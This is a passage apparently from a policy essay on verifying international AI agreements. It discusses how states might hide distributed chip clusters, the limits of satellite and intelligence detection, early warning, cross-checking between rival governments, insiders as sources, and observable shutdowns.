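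A violator might not need a large building. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips, each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, and connect 20 of them for one training run. In their example, this would cost 30 percent more than using a single site, which a government could easily afford. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need 10,000 in about two years.

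Intelligence agencies might also struggle to find small sites. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size at which public image searches begin to fail. This is a guess, and agencies may have better methods than outsiders know. But it suggests the agencies' main advantage is in recruiting people and intercepting messages, not in overhead imagery. Chip tracking and protected whistleblowers could provide some of the same information with less spying.

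### Would they find it in time?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* defines an early warning as one that arrives before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Outsiders can often give early warning of a new data center, because construction is slow, but they can't reliably do so for a forbidden run on existing chips, which may finish within hours. A government can also make satellite companies delay releasing their images.

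Spying is faster than open watching only if the agency already has access to the right network. It can then intercept a message that reveals a plan before training begins. A treaty could make agencies less dependent on such access by keeping inspectors at large sites and reserving open watching for construction and chip purchases, where there is more time to respond.

### Would both sides believe them?

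Chinese officials have dismissed findings from groups with American funding, and American officials would probably be just as wary of a group that depended on Beijing. Outsiders can also see less in China than in the United States, so Washington would have more gaps than Beijing to fill by other means.

Neither government has to trust the analysts if it can repeat their work. Both have satellites. They could agree in advance on how to estimate a building's capacity, then test the method on sites whose true capacity they know. If both got the same result at a disputed site, they could discuss it without revealing secret sources. This would work best for buildings and cooling equipment. It would not help with an anonymous report, because the other side couldn't question the informant.

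Baker and colleagues propose another compromise, in which a national verification office hires people from third countries to conduct interviews. Interviewees might find these interviewers less threatening than agents of a rival state, although the office would still answer to its own government.

### Could they see what the chips are doing?

The case for replacing espionage with open watching is weakest when the goal is to learn what a state is computing. According to Harack and colleagues, satellite images and other unilateral methods can show a state's broad investments in computing and power, but they don't reliably reveal its computations. Open sources may eventually show the effects of a forbidden model, such as sudden military or scientific advances, but Baker and colleagues warn that these signs might appear only after the model has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

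Espionage doesn't fully solve this problem. Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and other intelligence operations could provide reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centers compute. Scher and Thiergart suggest stealing a model to evaluate it if secure evaluation methods aren't available. But the thief would then have a copy of the dangerous model, and preventing such theft is one reason to build secure methods.

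Insiders are a better alternative as long as large projects still need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. However, they expect automation to reduce the number of people who would know about a violation, which would make both whistleblowing and recruiting spies harder.

Governments could also make compliance easier to see. If a pause required named buildings to shut down for months, outsiders could look for moving fans, vapor and warm coolers. Signs that a building was running would be evidence of a breach, whatever its chips were computing. The draft treaty already requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't verify their use, and it provides for inspections or other approved methods to confirm that they stay off. Open watching could add a public check. But shutting down a whole building would also stop its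 permitted work, so governments might accept such a rule only in an emergency.
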